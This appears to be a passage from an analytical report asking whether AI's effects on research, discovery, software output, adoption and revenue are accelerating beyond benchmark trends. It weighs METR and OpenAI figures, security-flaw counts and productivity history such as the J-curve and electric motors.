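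AI's contributions to one small research problem are easier to measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a set language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and this spring, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make training 1% faster. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have gained about 4% with $10,000.

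The best of these models were still cheaper than people for small improvements, up to a budget of about $3,300, above which people achieved more for the same money. The newer models clearly did better than the older ones, so AI's contribution was growing, but the test covered only six models and one problem, which volunteers had already optimized heavily. The results also predate the internal models behind METR's November estimate.

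METR wrote that AI can't yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the main parts of training a model at Anthropic, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

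## Whether AI's effects outside benchmarks are accelerating

AI's effects need to be measured directly, in research tasks completed, discoveries made, software released and money earned, because an index can accelerate without the effects accelerating too. The records for most of these measures are short, and their results conflict.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on how well AI does real research work. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the method. An AI classifier judges whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need, and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. A November update gives the share of tasks agents completed on their own.

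| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Rise in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

The odds of success on real work roughly tripled in seven months. That was fast, but much slower than on ARC-AGI-3, where the odds tripled every month.

A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through each month's two figures, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest update. The estimate is very rough, and two dates can't show whether the growth rate is rising. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*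 (2026). Learning to pick tasks that suit agents would have raised the success rate without any better models, while a shift to more ambitious tasks would mean the figures understate the improvement.

Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar for useful work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses 80% instead and estimates that agents reach this rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, which published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon. Estimates based on the ECI are 33 times longer for OpenAI (about nine hours) and 41 times longer for Google (about six hours). Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

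Part of the gap comes from the choice of people METR timed on its tasks. They were skilled professionals, but they were new to the code they worked on. METR's Thomas Kwa wrote in January, before Naam's posts, that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Naam accepts that experts might be as much as ten times faster, which would reduce his gaps to about three and four.

METR's tasks are also self-contained, and a computer scores most of them, while a researcher's request may be vague or depend on weeks of earlier work. Passing an automatic check is also easier than satisfying a colleague. In a test described in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's checks. At that rate, an agent that passes 80% of the time would produce acceptable work only about 40% of the time.

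Neither point affects the growth rate if the gap stays the same size. A 33-fold gap would then leave real work five doublings behind the benchmark, or about 18 months at METR's latest pace. METR's original paper gives some support for a constant gap. A review on emptysqua.re notes that models in the paper improved at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks. But Naam reports that the gap is widening. He found that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

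The same data can support both him and his critics, depending on the success rate used. Extending the rough curves above to 80% gives a horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, while the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold. Agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, and many failures on short tasks probably have little to do with length. In a guest post on Noahpinion about OpenAI's earlier figures, Naam noted that agents failed to complete 14% of tasks under 15 minutes without help. If one task in ten is impossible because the request is unclear or a tool is broken, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

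Naam is right about the level, since a benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean that AI can reliably do several hours of work at an AI company. His argument about the slope is weaker because it relies on the success rate most distorted by failures unrelated to task length.

### Much more agent work, similar progress

Infobae reports that agent work per OpenAI researcher rose 11-fold between May and October, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September.

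These figures measure effort, which should lead to better models, but the rate of improvement has changed little. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indices use different tests, so the difference may not reflect faster progress. Some of the effect may not be visible yet, because agents' work in October could mostly benefit models that OpenAI hasn't released.

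OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a researcher who would give up 40% of the team thinks agents raise output per person by at least two-thirds. The trade is hypothetical, and that minimum is much smaller than the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's Slack polls.

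Agents' success also varies by type of task. They completed 79% of tasks in monitoring a training run, 43% in building research infrastructure and 25% in writing code to run finished models. OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind its recent models, though some working on GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

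Judgment remains the clearest weakness of AI agents. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The original papers' authors rejected both papers the agents wrote, though knowing that AI had written them may have made the authors harsher. Two cases also can't show how fast agents' judgment is improving.

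### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

Research tasks are only a means to discoveries, and some fields keep good public records of their discoveries. Cunningham and Rush (2026), in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, looked for changes in slope in every such record they could find, with January 2026 as the likely date of a break. AI agents gathered the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

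The clearest change is in the discovery of security flaws in software. The table scales the 2026 counts up to a full year to compare them with 2025.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
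| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

That is a sharp acceleration, though the records link only a small part of it to AI at Firefox and Microsoft. People who find flaws don't always mention AI, and they may also be searching harder because they fear what attackers could do with AI. Harm has risen less. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws known to have been used in attacks rose 10% from the previous half-year, while the number of disclosed flaws rose 45%. Attacks often come months or years after disclosure, so this gap could close.

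It's also unclear how long the new pace can last. Old programs contain a limited number of flaws. If AI is mostly clearing that backlog, disclosures will peak and then fall, even if AI keeps getting better at finding flaws.

Mathematics has probably accelerated too, but the evidence is harder to interpret because more papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. Researchers submitted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint archive arXiv in July 2026, compared with 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers don't contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. It also found that output per author had risen since late 2022, mainly because papers have more authors.

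Lists of famous open problems avoid this weakness, but they provide few data points. Mathematicians solved 13 of Ben Green's 100 open problems between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. By mid-August 2026 there had been progress on three more, two of them with contributions from AI. At the earlier rate, there would be about a one-in-nine chance of three or more in that time, and one of the three results settles only half of its problem. Naam mentions that OpenAI has since announced an AI-generated proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. If the proof holds up, it will be a remarkable result, but one solved problem isn't enough to establish a rate.

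METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and its developers have credited none of those gains to AI. Gurobi, a program for solving planning problems, became 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% faster in its last four yearly releases. An AI system holds the accepted record for training a small image classifier, but the improvement was no bigger than many earlier ones.

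Cunningham and Rush find the result for algorithms puzzling, since researchers have reported many AI-driven optimizations. Their suggested explanations include differences in spending, in how well AI suits each field and in how much companies keep secret. A computer can measure a program's speed at least as easily as it can confirm a security flaw, so ease of checking can't fully explain the result. Spending may explain more, because Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws. Secrecy matters most for AI research, where a company that found a better algorithm would have good reason not to publish it.

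### More code than software

AI has increased activity more than output in ordinary programming too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

A simple version of the weak-links argument could explain these numbers. If writing code is 36% of the work of producing a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), a release that took 100 hours would take 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77 hours, and the same people could produce 30% more releases. Making the coding instantaneous would raise the gain only to 56%. The argument doesn't explain the missing downloads, which may be because few people want the new programs or have found them yet.

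This study compares output with and without AI tools, so it measures the size of an effect but not whether the effect is growing faster each year. National productivity statistics track change over time, but they vary too much to settle the matter yet. If the firms using AI produced 22% of US output and became 10% more productive over three years, they would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth in national productivity. Ordinary swings are larger than that. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US labour productivity fell by more than 1% in 2022 and rose by more than 2% in 2024. A few good or bad quarters therefore aren't evidence of whether AI has raised growth.

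### Adoption and revenue

The share of US firms reporting AI use on the same US Census Bureau question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is half a percentage point a month, or growth of about 35% a year.

An earlier Census series started lower and grew faster in percentage terms. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) reported that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, about a third of a percentage point a month. The levels in the two series aren't comparable, because the earlier survey asked only about AI used to produce goods and services. Still, the pattern looks like the first half of an S-curve. Surveys like this also count a firm once, whether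 it uses AI for one email or for most of its work.

Revenue measures how much customers pay for AI and may reflect how much they use it. The table gives annualized revenue, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. None of these figures is audited.

| Company | Date | Annualized revenue | Doubling time since the previous figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of 2024 | $6 billion | | Company |
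| OpenAI | End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | 7 months | Company |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | 7 to 8 months | Press report |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Near $70 billion | 2 months | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | About $1 billion | | Company |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | Over $5 billion | 3 months | Company |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $14 billion | 4 months | Company |
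| Anthropic | July 2026 | Over $65 billion | 2 to 3 months | Unnamed source |

OpenAI's revenue grew at a nearly constant rate until August 2026, based on figures in Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025* (2026) and The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion* (2026). The September figure, from Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), would mean a rise of about 75% in six weeks. More likely, the August figure was out of date or the August and September reports define revenue differently.

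Anthropic's growth rate may have risen in 2026, but the evidence for this depends on the last figure, from Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026), which relies on one source. Newsroom America mentions that Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. Listed companies have to publish audited accounts, so better evidence should follow.

Revenue is the strongest sign of rapid growth outside benchmarks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* notes that AI companies' revenue, effective compute and time horizons have all been growing about tenfold a year, and leans toward calling this a coincidence. But revenue reflects what customers expect to gain, which can differ from what they do gain, and some customers are start-ups spending investors' money. Revenue growth also has to slow soon, because the two companies together take in roughly $100 billion a year,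 and at tenfold growth that would equal world economic output within three years. A slowdown in revenue growth over that period therefore won't be evidence that AI has stopped improving.

### Why effects may come late

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why AI hadn't automated more hour-long work if it could do hour-long tasks. People still spent much of their time writing emails, even though most emails take less than an hour to write.

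Economists faced a similar puzzle with computers. Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US labour productivity had been growing by about 1.5% a year since 1973, roughly half as fast as in the decades before. Computers did raise that growth rate, but later than people expected. It almost doubled for about ten years from 1995, then fell back.

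Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1900 and did not supply half until around 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer had to be built around the shafts, so owners could use single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But few owners would abandon a factory that still worked. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David linked roughly half of that to the new motors.

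Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe a further effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a company adopts a new technology, its staff spend time training, setting up new procedures and reorganizing data. Official statistics count those hours as input but mostly don't count what they produce as output, so measured productivity is at first too low. Later the company benefits from this uncounted investment, and measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity.

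Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In year 1, 20 of them design new methods instead of producing. In year 2, 10 are still designing, and the half-finished methods make everyone 15% more productive. From year 3, all 100 are producing again and are 30% more productive than at the start. The second row values the design work at the output those workers would otherwise have produced.

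| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 80 | 103.5 | 130 | 130 |
| Output including the new methods | 100 | 100 | 115 | 130 | 130 |

Measured productivity can fall by 20% and then grow by 29% and 26% in successive years when the true gains are 0%, 15% and 13%. Anyone who saw only the measured figures might conclude first that the technology had failed and then that progress had accelerated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for hidden investment connected with computers, US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than measured at the end of 2017.

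People can use these histories to excuse any disappointing technology by saying that its benefits are still to come. David's electric motors are a famous case partly because their benefits did eventually come. We can distinguish delayed benefits from ones that will never come only if each explanation makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
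|---|---|---|
| Firms have yet to reorganize | Firms that redesign their work around AI pull ahead of firms that only buy it | Redesigned firms do no better after several years |
| J-curve | Measured productivity sags at adopting firms, then overshoots | It stays low after spending on reorganization levels off |
| Few firms use AI seriously | Users gain now, and national figures improve as adoption spreads | Heavy use spreads and national growth doesn't change |
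| Essential steps still need people | Staff time and costs shift to those steps, and output jumps when AI takes one over | AI takes over the slow steps and output hardly rises |
| AI's effects are small | Experienced users gain little, and customers eventually spend less | Users' gains and spending both keep growing |

The evidence so far best fits the essential-steps explanation, since coding rose much more than releases, but it doesn't yet rule out the others. Software downloads offer a fairly quick test. If users just haven't found the new programs yet, downloads of 2026 releases should catch up with those of earlier releases at the same age. If they're still behind after two or three years, much of the extra code probably had little value.

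The delay should be shorter than it was for electric motors, because most firms can use AI on the computers they already own. New employees at Anthropic started asking Claude most of their questions after six months. Redesigning a hospital or a government office around AI will take much longer, and firms may wait until agents are reliable enough to justify it. METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of more than 98% to be worth automating.
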